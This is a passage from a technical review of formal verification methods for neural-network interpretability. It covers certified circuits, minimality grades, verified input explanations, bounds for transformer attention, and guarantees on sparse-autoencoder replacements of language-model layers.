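In the second paper, *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers. They ranked the features entering the final layer by their contribution to the predicted class, then added them one at a time until they reproduced the prediction. This typically took one to seven features, depending on the model. Often-active features were not always selected. In one class, a feature was active in 78.1% of images but selected in only 10.0%. Mined patterns can't make this distinction because they depend only on frequency.

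VisionLogic labels a feature by blurring parts of the image until the feature falls below its usual level for that class. Some features responded to bird beaks, and one responded to both fox ears and church tops. In a study with 465 participants, people who saw these explanations predicted how a model would classify huskies and wolves 25% more accurately than people who saw none. The explanations didn't help with two kinds of fox.

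Some of the labels may be less specific than they appear. For the classifier ResNet-50, the blurred area typically covered 46% of the image. Blurring the area VisionLogic chose turned off 90% of the features tested, but blurring random rectangles of about the same size turned off 81%. Because VisionLogic selects features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, it also doesn't test whether the classifier would make the same prediction without them.

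## Can a verifier certify a circuit?

A circuit, unlike a minimal proved pattern, has to produce the network's output when everything outside it is patched. Researchers normally test this on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every input in a region.

### Running a network beside its circuit

A circuit is input-robust if, with fixed patch values outside it, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's output throughout the region. For a network f, a circuit C, patch values α and a region Z, the condition is

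|f_C(z; α) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

The region is usually a set of small boxes, each around one example.

A verifier checks one network at a time, but this condition involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore build a combined network from the original and a copy in which patch values replace everything outside the circuit. The combined network feeds the same input to both halves and outputs both results. That the results differ by at most δ is then an ordinary output property, which α,β-CROWN can try to prove.

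Giving the network and the circuit the same input tightens the bound on their difference. On the small box, where x1 lies between 1 and 2 and x2 between −0.5 and 0.5, the three-neuron network outputs 2·x1. If the circuit is h1, with h2 patched to 1.5 and h3 to zero, it outputs x1 + x2 + 1.5. Both outputs range from 2 to 4, so bounding them separately shows only that they differ by at most 2. With a shared input, the difference is x1 − x2 − 1.5, which lies between −1 and 1, so the circuit is input-robust for δ = 1.

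This result depends on the patch value, because patching h2 with zero gives a larger error. Hadad and colleagues define a patching-robust circuit to remove that dependence. The circuit runs on a fixed reference input, while the parts outside it take the values they would have if the full network ran on an input from the region. For every such input, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the full network's output on the reference input.

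To check this, one half of the combined network runs the full network on a varying input and passes the required activations to the other half, which runs the circuit on the reference input. At the reference input (1.5, 0), the example network outputs 3. Across the small box, h2 ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, so the circuit outputs between 2 and 4 and is again robust for δ = 1. A combined network with three branches can check both kinds of robustness at once by varying the circuit's input and the source of the patches separately. This is a harder test, and the largest error in the example rises to 2.

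Activation patterns appear in this process only as cases in the verifier's search. The verifier splits on unstable ReLUs in the combined network, so each case is a partial activation pattern across all of that network's branches. It returns yes, a counterexample or a timeout. The explanation lists parts without their on/off states, so one certified circuit may cover many activation patterns.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

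Researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades using a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. It has six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = x2 XOR x2 = 0.

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components, which equals x2 because the duplicates cancel. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its components also equals x2 for every input.

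| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is impossible to remove alone | all six |
| Locally minimal | No component can be removed alone | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can be removed, whatever its size | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The full network isn't locally minimal, because it stays faithful without v6. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} isn't subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful. Hadad and colleagues use {v1, …, v5} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five components changes the output, so the circuit is also locally minimal.

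The circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} are different explanations of the same network. One reads x2 directly, while the other recovers it from x1 and x1 XOR x2. Both are faithful, and neither contains anything unnecessary. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that, in general, proofs of these properties certify a circuit's behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit.

### When greedy removal is enough

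Hadad and colleagues' main algorithm applies Coarsen's one-pass procedure to circuits. It works backwards from the last layer and removes a component if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still faithful. An earlier paper, *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021), used verifiers in a similar way to make networks smaller while keeping them provably equivalent to the original, exactly or within a tolerance.

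One pass over n components takes n checks. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but may take around n² checks. A binary search needs about log n checks but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

Cancellation can prevent all three methods from finding a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1. Replacing either ReLU with zero changes the output, so greedy removal keeps both. Removing both would leave x, the network's original output.

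A single greedy pass does reach a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component c. When the algorithm tested removing c, the remaining circuit still contained that smaller circuit, so it was faithful by monotonicity and the algorithm would have removed c. The cancelling ReLUs violate monotonicity, because x alone is faithful but x + ReLU(x) is not.

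Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under three conditions. The check must cover input and patching robustness together, the patching region must contain the input region, and the network's activations must be "closed under concatenation". This last condition means that if some components take their activations from one input and others from another, a single input in the patching region must be able to produce all of those activations. The proof shows that adding a component to the circuit replaces its patch with another allowed value, which the earlier check already covered.

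The closure condition is very hard to meet. On the small box, the second-layer neuron h4 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5) equals 0.5 at the input (1, 0), where h1 = h2 = 1, and 2.5 at (2, 0). No input gives both h1 = h2 = 1 and h4 = 2.5, because the first layer determines h4. The same problem arises for any later neuron whose value varies over the region, so ordinary networks with several layers don't satisfy the condition as Hadad and colleagues state it. The verifier's proof that a particular circuit is faithful is still valid, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that greedy removal made the circuit subset-minimal.

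### A lower limit on circuit size

If faithfulness is monotonic, failed removals also show how small a faithful circuit could be. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of components that cannot all be left out of a faithful circuit, so every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set, and a smallest hitting set is also a smallest faithful circuit.

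In the earlier patching test on the pattern (on, on, off), for example, replacing either h1 or h2 with zero left the output positive, but replacing both did not. If a circuit counts as faithful when its output stays positive, h1 and h2 form a blocking set, and either neuron alone is a smallest circuit.

The algorithm tests the removal of single components, then pairs, then triples, and collects the blocking sets it finds. It then computes the smallest hitting set of these blocking sets and uses the verifier to check whether it is a faithful circuit. The size of this hitting set is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, so if the set is itself a faithful circuit, no smaller one exists.

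Hadad and colleagues ran this on 50 images of digits with a network of 34 neurons, which has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons. None of the greedy circuits was smaller than its lower limit, and some matched it. This is consistent with monotonicity but doesn't prove it, and the limits are guaranteed only if monotonicity holds.

### Certified circuits against sampled ones

The main experiments use four image data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images (TaxiNet). The TaxiNet network outputs a number used to guide a taxiing aircraft. The circuit's parts are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit covers three test images and a small box of inputs around each. Hadad and colleagues compare greedy removal using the verifier with a version that checks only the three images.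 Both versions patch the removed parts with zero.

| Data | Parts in network | Sampled circuit: parts | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuit: parts | Seconds to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

On average, finding a sampled circuit took about 0.3 seconds or less. All the certified circuits are robust because the algorithm removes a part only when the verifier has proved that the rest is robust. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out while checking a sampled circuit.

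Matching the network on three images is poor evidence that a circuit will match it on nearby inputs, even though the certified circuits needed few extra parts. But testing on three images is a weak baseline. Checking many random points in each box, or using an attack to search for disagreements, might have exposed many of the failures without a proof. Hadad and colleagues didn't compare against either method, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a proof adds to thorough testing.

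The patching experiment compared certified circuits with ones found by patching with zero or average values. The table shows how often the uncertified circuits stayed within the tolerance when the patches could vary.

| Data | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: robust | Parts: zero, mean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 |
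| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 |

Again, every certified circuit is robust. The CIFAR-10 percentages are less certain because they exclude the 31% of cases in which the verifier timed out. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took an hour and a half on average and removed only about six of the 72 filters.

For digits, the certified circuits are smaller than the others, probably because their patches come from images almost identical to the reference image. Replacing a part's value with such a patch changes little. If the box shrank to a single point, patching would change nothing and even an empty circuit would pass. One run in the minimality experiments did return an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded. Yavuz's test on capital cities had the same weakness, since the replacement values hardly varied. A small patching-robust circuit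 may therefore reflect a narrow choice of patches rather than a compact mechanism.

### What the certificate covers

The certified regions are small. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 in images of digits and 0.001 in images of traffic signs. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit for digits to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified ones grew to an average of 28.75 neurons.

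That average probably reflects timeouts. The experiment compares only the score for the correct class, which at most 25 of the 34 neurons can affect: the 24 hidden neurons and one of the ten output neurons. The certified circuits must therefore have included output neurons with no effect on that score, presumably because the verifier ran out of time before proving that they could be removed. As with Coarsen's patterns, a part can belong to a certified circuit without being necessary.

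Because the criterion compares only one score, a certified circuit could also rank another class first. For digits, the circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2. The size of a circuit and the advantage of certifying it depend heavily on what counts as agreement. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the circuit to preserve at least half of the network's margin between the top class and the runner-up, the certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, and 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. When they required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's, the certified circuits averaged 28.1 neurons, and only 6% of the sampled ones were robust.

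An input-robust circuit comes with a proof that bounds its error within a stated scope. The proof covers only one intervention, patching with the chosen value, and it doesn't show what any part of the circuit represents.

Hadad and colleagues examine meaning only informally. For one bird photograph, the certified circuit included a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit lacked. On an altered copy of the photograph, this filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where much of the alteration was. The three filters the circuits shared gave negative or near-zero values there. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the extra filter may help stabilise the circuit, but one image is not enough to establish this.

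### Proofs about inputs instead of parts

Researchers were already using verifiers to explain predictions in terms of inputs. A provably sufficient explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the predicted class when their values are held fixed, however the other features change within a stated limit. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is again greedy removal, with the verifier checking whether each feature can be left out.

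This problem is monotonic without any special conditions, because holding one more pixel fixed leaves fewer inputs to check, whereas adding a part to a circuit changes the function it computes. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete problems such as verification. It requires finding a set that is sufficient for every allowed input and ruling out all smaller sets.

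Timeouts are a serious problem here too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) applied the standard definition to a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. Explanations for three images contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels and took an average of four hours to compute. The verifier found no counterexamples, so every pixel in them was included because a check had timed out.

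Their alternative is to label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The explanations were about the same size, at 457 pixels, but 207 of those pixels now had a counterexample showing that they mattered. The average time fell to 74 minutes. The same labels could separate the parts of a certified circuit that the verifier has shown to be necessary from the parts it couldn't decide about.

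Activation patterns again help only with the search. Successive checks differ by only a few pixels, so De Palma and colleagues save the partial patterns where one branch-and-bound search stopped and can start the next search from them. *FAME* (2026) instead gains speed by using approximate bounds to find explanations for a residual network on CIFAR-10, then measures how far those explanations may be from minimal.

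Sufficient pixel sets and circuits complement each other, since the pixels show which parts of an image guarantee the answer, but only the circuit describes what happens inside the network.

### Other certificates for circuits

Each of Hadad and colleagues' circuits describes three images, so another three images of the same digit may give a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this instability. They run an existing circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep only the parts that it selects consistently. Their theorem guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that decisions to include or exclude a part would stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or replacements in the set of examples. The formula is

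r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where p is the chance of leaving out each example and τ is the required consistency. With the usual settings for image classifiers, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Larger sets of examples allowed values of r up to 59.

This method needs no verifier, so it works on much larger networks. For ResNet-101, an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the network's parts and correctly classified 95% of images from their own class. Uncertified circuits kept 70% of the parts and scored 83%, while the full network scored 78%. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%.

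Those scores are a reason to doubt that the circuits are faithful, because a circuit that is nearly always right where the network is nearly always wrong isn't reproducing what the network does. The test also uses only images from the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Anani and colleagues certify that the list of parts is stable, but not that those parts behave like the network.

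Two other projects certify parts of language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check small circuits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. It certifies that the token a head attends to most stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens.

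Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that detect repeated tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 60 prompts containing a repeated name. With changes of up to 0.0005, they certified the first head on all 60 prompts but the second on only one. The second head had shown the expected behaviour on only 36 of the unaltered prompts.

Even changes two to four times larger than this span only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The bounds on a head's top token are fully analytical for the first layer. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues estimate part of the error from samples and add a safety margin, so those results are not complete proofs.

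## How far do these proofs reach into language models?

It is hard to prove stronger claims than those certified for GPT-2's attention heads, partly because a typical language model doesn't have an exact affine map for each activation pattern. Each layer of a transformer first uses attention to combine the activation vectors of different tokens (words or parts of words). A block of neurons, the MLP, then updates each vector separately. Both steps involve operations that aren't piecewise linear.

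### What breaks the exact picture

GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which multiplies a neuron's total z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It outputs 0.84 for a total of 1 and −0.16 for a total of −1. Its slope changes smoothly, so the neuron has no state in which it is exactly linear. A verifier can still enclose the curve between two lines. Splitting on a ReLU leaves a straight line in each half, but the halves of a split GELU are still curved, so more splitting tightens the bounds without making them exact.

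Attention introduces products of variables. To set how much one token draws on another, a head computes a query vector for the first and a key vector for the second, multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. Both vectors depend on the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), which calls self-attention the most challenging part to verify, bounds each product between two planes. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between −1 and 1. One valid upper plane is 1 + q − k. At q = −1 and k = 1, it gives the exact product, −1. At q = 1 and k = −1, it gives 3, although the product is still −1. The plane 1 − q + k is exact at the second point but too high at the first.

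Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes. The lower of the two at any point is

1 + q − k − ReLU(2q − 2k),

so a ReLU reappears inside the verifier, which can use existing ReLU methods to find a good plane. This improved precision on most of 1,400 test problems, though the networks were small sentiment classifiers and TinyBERT, a compressed language model. The state of the added ReLU shows only which plane is tighter, so it says nothing about how the transformer computes.

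After computing the scores, the head applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Each token's share therefore depends on every other token's score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) considers a verifier that knows only a separate range for each score. It proves that a weighted sum of the shares is lowest when each score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, and that with K tokens only K + 1 of the 2ᴷ such combinations need checking. In small attention networks that distinguish a handwritten 0 from a 1, checking these combinations raised the percentage of images certified against pixel changes of 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and changes of 0.02, the percentage rose from 3.3% to only 12.9%.

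Normalisation is the remaining obstacle. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, which introduces a square root and a division by a quantity that varies with the input.

Attention does have linear regions in a limiting case. Multiplying the scores by an ever larger constant makes softmax give nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring token. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, show that in this limit, with the keys held fixed, each head divides the space of queries into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can score highest. These cells form the same kind of diagram as Ma and Wolfinger's token cells. For N tokens, H heads per layer, L layers and vectors of length d, the maximum number of regions grows like N raised to the power L × min(H, d − 1). GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the exponent would be 144, and doubling the length of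 the text would multiply the maximum by about 2 × 10⁴³. Ordinary softmax favours the same token but gives the others some weight, so the cells only approximate a real head and are least accurate near their boundaries.

### Patterns in a small ReLU transformer

A transformer with ReLU neurons has exact activation patterns in its MLPs, even though its attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. Each pattern corresponds to a region in the space of vectors entering the MLP, not in the space of texts.

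*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) counts these patterns in a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters and 256 neurons per MLP. The network reads sequences of three kinds of brackets and outputs, at each position, the token's type, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. Across 220,738 samples, the MLP in layer 0 produced 67,313 distinct patterns and the one in layer 1 produced 145,834. With one pattern for every 3.3 samples in layer 0 and one for every 1.5 in layer 1, a list of affine maps would be almost as unwieldy as the samples.

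McCann concludes that many neurons jointly divide quantities such as depth into steps, and that single neurons don't have separate roles. The counts alone don't establish this, because eighteen neurons with clear, separate meanings could produce 262,144 patterns if they switched independently. McCann's readable account of the algorithm, in which one attention head tracks depth and another finds the matching bracket type, relies mainly on the weights and on removing parts of the network.

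These MLPs also have no biases, so every boundary passes through the origin and scaling a vector never changes its activation pattern. Black and colleagues' argument that scaling can change what a direction represents therefore doesn't apply to them.

### Active features as an activation pattern

Researchers who study larger models often interpret a replacement network instead of the model's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes

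a = φ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec,

where the entries of a are called features and x̂ should be close to x. A transcoder has the same form but imitates the MLP's output. If φ is a ReLU, this is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and each feature is a neuron. Training keeps most features at zero for any given input. To interpret an activation, researchers list the features that are on and read their labels, which a language model usually writes. That list is the activation pattern of the replacement network.

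*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) extends this to two other common choices of φ, JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU outputs z if z exceeds a set threshold and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the K largest totals and sets the rest to zero. As with ReLU, the inputs with a given set of active features form a convex region on which the autoencoder is a single affine map, but the output can now jump at a boundary between regions.

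Feature patterns are easier to read than ordinary activation patterns because all the regions share one dictionary. A feature adds the same direction, its column of W_dec, wherever it is on. Budd and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with a separate map for each region could reconstruct activations more accurately than a sparse autoencoder. However, its features in one region would have no connection to those in another.

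That vocabulary may not reflect anything the model learned. Budd and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained ones. The vocabulary also doesn't carry over between models, so a proof about active features applies only to one trained model. When McCann applied an autoencoder from one bracket transformer to another trained from a different random seed, it reconstructed internal activations worse than a constant guess would. It regained nearly all its accuracy when the second model's activations were rotated to match those of the first.

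### How far can a replacement be from the original?

To check a replacement network, Ladner and Althoff define δ-equivalence. Let f be part of a model, g its replacement and H a set of activation vectors. The two are δ-equivalent on H if

‖f(h) − g(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

which means that no coordinate of their outputs differs by more than δ. For a sparse autoencoder, f simply returns h. As with certified circuits in image classifiers, the verifier runs both parts on the same input and bounds the difference.

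The encoder is linear up to φ, so the verifier can compute each feature's exact range over a box, just as it can for first-layer neurons. It then replaces each ReLU with a slope and an error range. The slope is 1 for a feature that is always on in the box, 0 for one that is always off, and between 0 and 1 for one that could be either. If M is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the replacement is the single matrix W_dec M W_enc plus an error range. The same matrix product gives the exact map for one activation pattern, where every slope is 0 or 1. For GPT-2 the resulting matrix is only 768 by 768, although the autoencoder has 24,576 features. Checking one layer for one sentence took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

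Ladner and Althoff build the boxes from samples. They choose a word in a sentence, run the model on paraphrases of the text before it, and record the word's activation vector at each layer. The box for a layer extends from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each coordinate. No proof connects the box to the input text, so the activation vector for a paraphrase outside the sample may fall outside the box. Almost none of the points inside the box correspond to any sentence.

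For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verified δ was below 1, and the model's own activations changed by similar amounts under such inputs. The bounds grew in later layers. The errors that an automated attack found also grew, so a loose verifier can't be the only cause of the larger bounds. Ladner and Althoff consider the later replacements arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

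They then retrained the autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the error set that a verifier computes. This made the verified bound about 90% tighter, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9. But the guarantee still allows an error far larger than the variation it is meant to cover. The median bound was about 50, while in half of the boxes no coordinate moves more than 0.69 from the centre.

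The training also made the bound worse near the original sentence. In uniform boxes that allowed each coordinate to change by only 0.01, the median bound rose from 11 to 30. At 0.1, it fell from 320 to 95. The retrained autoencoder's error starts higher but grows more slowly as the box widens.

### Do the same features stay on?

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the same features stay active, so Ladner and Althoff also tracked the 20 strongest features across the box. Their overlap score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. The table shows the lowest overlap an attack found, averaged across layers, for boxes built from three kinds of paraphrase.

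| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All content words replaced | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
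| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An overlap of 0.37 means the two lists share about 11 of their 20 features, and 0.79 means they share about 18. Seven of the nine single-synonym replacements kept roughly 15 or more of the 20 features, while full rewrites kept between 5 and 14.

More features stayed stable in GPT-2's transcoders than in its autoencoders, although the transcoders' verified errors were generally larger. Stable features are therefore poor evidence that a replacement is faithful to the original model. For example, a network whose biases kept the same features on for every input would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing about the model it replaced.

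The attack may choose any point in the box, so these figures, including the 0.37 for GPT-2 mentioned near the start, don't measure the effect of real paraphrases. In their main example, Ladner and Althoff ask Gemma 2 2B how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the top eight features for "culture" concern biology. One permitted edit changes "someone" to "somebody". The attack found a point in the resulting box where all four biological features drop out of the top eight, but Ladner and Althoff don't report a sentence that produces this point. A safety monitor that reads the features of actual text might never encounter it.

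An attack can show only that overlap can fall to a certain level. To prove that it can't fall further, the verifier uses the range of values each feature can take. A feature is certain to stay in the top K if fewer than K others can reach its lowest value. Suppose K = 2 and four features have ranges of 5 to 7, 3 to 6, 1 to 4 and 0 to 2. Only one other feature can reach 5, so the 5-to-7 feature must stay. Two others can reach 3, so the 3-to-6 feature isn't guaranteed to stay. If s features are certain to stay, the overlap is at least s/(2K − s), which is 1/3 here.

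For the retrained GPT-2 autoencoders at layer 6, the verifier could guarantee only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features, an overlap of 0.05 to 0.08. The true figure may be higher, because the method lets every competing feature reach its maximum at once, even though all the features depend on the same vector.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low figure to GPT-2, because swapping one word for a synonym changes its next-token prediction in 21% of paraphrases. But the prediction stays the same in the other 79%, and the 21% was measured on real sentences, while the feature guarantee covers every point in a box. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the low figure comes from a fragile model, a fragile replacement or a loose bound.

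The verifier can prove far more about features that stay off. In the standard autoencoder at layer 6, an average of 74 features were on at the original activation and 8,433 were on somewhere in the box. The verifier proved that the other 16,143 stay off throughout the box, which makes them stable neurons. A monitor could use such a proof to rule out a feature for every activation in the box, although the model might still represent the same concept in a way the autoencoder misses.

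TopK makes stability harder to prove because whether a feature is on depends on the values of the other features. For the Llama autoencoder at layer 1, the verifier couldn't determine whether 5,336 of the 131,072 features were on or off with one synonym, and this rose to 131,037 with full rewrites. It still proved a median error bound of 1.9 for the full rewrites. A verifier can therefore bound a replacement's output even when it can prove almost nothing about which features produce that output.

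### From single layers to a whole model

Ladner and Althoff propose to certify a whole model one block at a time. Each block's possible outputs would have to fit inside the box assumed for the next block for the separate proofs to form a chain from the input text to the prediction. They have not achieved this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the current boxes are about five times too small.

That gap may be hard to close. In their tests with uniform boxes, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the retrained autoencoder's median bound from 95 to about 18,100. Chaining together bounds this large would not support any useful claim about features.

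### Certifying the average instead

A weaker guarantee is easier to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the rest of the model unchanged, and measure its prediction loss on ordinary text. They bound the original model's average loss by adding

- the loss with the reconstruction in place,
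- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes,
- an allowance for features that didn't appear in earlier calibration text,
- a margin for sampling error.

The bound holds with high probability over the choice of test text. If the bound is below the loss from assigning every token equal probability, the paper counts the autoencoder as preserving enough information to certify the model.

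For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the bound was 7.9 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for guessing. The model's measured loss was 5.3 bits, with its predictions mixed equally with uniform guesses to keep the loss finite. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, no amount of extra test text could bring the bound below the loss from guessing. With the reconstruction at layer 4, the model's top prediction matched the original model's 0.8% of the time, compared with 67% at layer 30.

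Beating uniform guesses is a low standard, and the bound covers only the average. The method is more useful for comparing layers. Its results for Llama do not necessarily contradict Ladner and Althoff's finding that replacements get worse in later layers. Ladner and Althoff bound the largest numerical error at the layer itself, while Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measure the effect on the final prediction, and an error introduced late passes through fewer layers that could amplify it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also found that Llama's later reconstructions were themselves better, whereas the choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2.

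*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, which covers simple models refitted to extract information from the reconstruction. It doesn't cover the language model's own later layers, because they aren't refitted.

### Building a model that a solver can check

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Neel Somani changes the model instead of bounding its curved parts. Somani trained a GPT-2-sized model and replaced, one by one, the components that make verification difficult.

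| Part | Usual version | Somani's version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | GELU | LeakyReLU, with slope 1 above zero and a small slope α below |
| Attention weights | Softmax | Sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and gives many tokens exactly zero weight |
| Normalisation | Division by the standard deviation | Fixed scaling, merged into nearby weights |
| Query-key product | Learned vectors | A short program, in the verified circuit only |

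The first three changes raised the loss on web text only slightly, from 3.134 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way to 3.206. Removing normalisation accounted for just 0.009 of the increase.

The program in the last row chooses which tokens a head reads, using only token identities and positions. Once the prompt is known, the choice is fixed and the rest of the head is linear, so the LeakyReLUs are the only nonlinear parts of the circuit. For each prompt, the verifier computes the sign of every neuron's total in exact fractions. Each sign fixes that neuron's slope, and the circuit reduces to an affine map, as a ReLU network does when its activation pattern is known, except that neurons that are off have slope α instead of 0.

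Somani applied this to the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The final circuit is a chain with three edges, from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from there to a program head, and from the head to the output. On 1,280 prompts, half for each mark, it passed four checks:

1. It chooses the same mark as a reference program on every prompt.
2. Changes to irrelevant content don't affect the choice.
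3. Each edge is necessary, in that patching it with zero changes the choice on at least one prompt.
4. The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each coordinate of the final activation vector.

All the checks together took 67 seconds.

Some of these checks are less demanding than they sound. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough for the first check, though exact arithmetic removes any doubt about rounding. Removing any edge from a chain cuts the output off from the prompt, so the circuit presumably gives the same answer every time and fails on half the prompts, which matches the 640 failures Somani found for each edge.

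The fourth check covers a continuous set of changes, but they come after the last neuron, so they can't switch any neuron on or off. The proof needs only the gap between the two scores and the difference between their output weights. It doesn't show that an activation pattern stays constant across a region.

Pattern boundaries did cause problems in an earlier model with about 8,000 parameters, which used a piecewise-linear form of normalisation. In one training run, half the inputs for each task were so close to a boundary that a change of 0.001 could move them across it. The verifier returned "unknown" for those inputs, although it found no wrong decisions. Removing normalisation solved the problem.

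### What the quotation-mark proof leaves open

The verified circuit can do the task, but the full model can do it almost as well without the circuit's program head. Somani's search had selected two attention heads for the task. With both removed, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts by other routes. When Somani replaced the heads with programs and fine-tuned the whole model, it reached perfect accuracy but could still do the task without the programs. Somani therefore trained only the program heads' weights and froze the rest. This guarantees that training added no new routes around the programs, but the existing ones remain.

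The proof also doesn't show that the learned attention followed the same rule before the program replaced it. It doesn't extend beyond the listed prompts either, since the solver found a counterexample among shorter synthetic inputs.

Somani turned to construction because searches for circuits had repeatedly come close but failed. The first circuit for choosing between square and curly closing brackets got every prompt used to find it right, but only 247 of 256 new ones. A second circuit, found by searching on more data, got 255 of 256. The third got all 512 new prompts right, but it kept all 144 attention heads, so it does little to locate the behaviour. The search may have missed a smaller exact circuit, and Somani gives no formal proof for the large one.

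Choosing a bracket and choosing a quotation mark both require detecting an opening symbol and copying its type. The difference in circuit size therefore seems to reflect how this model distributes the two behaviours rather than how complicated they are, so a task with a short description won't necessarily have a small circuit.

### Two routes to a proof

The two projects prove different kinds of claims.

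| | Ladner and Althoff | *Towards Verifiable Transformers* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Existing language models | A rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 |
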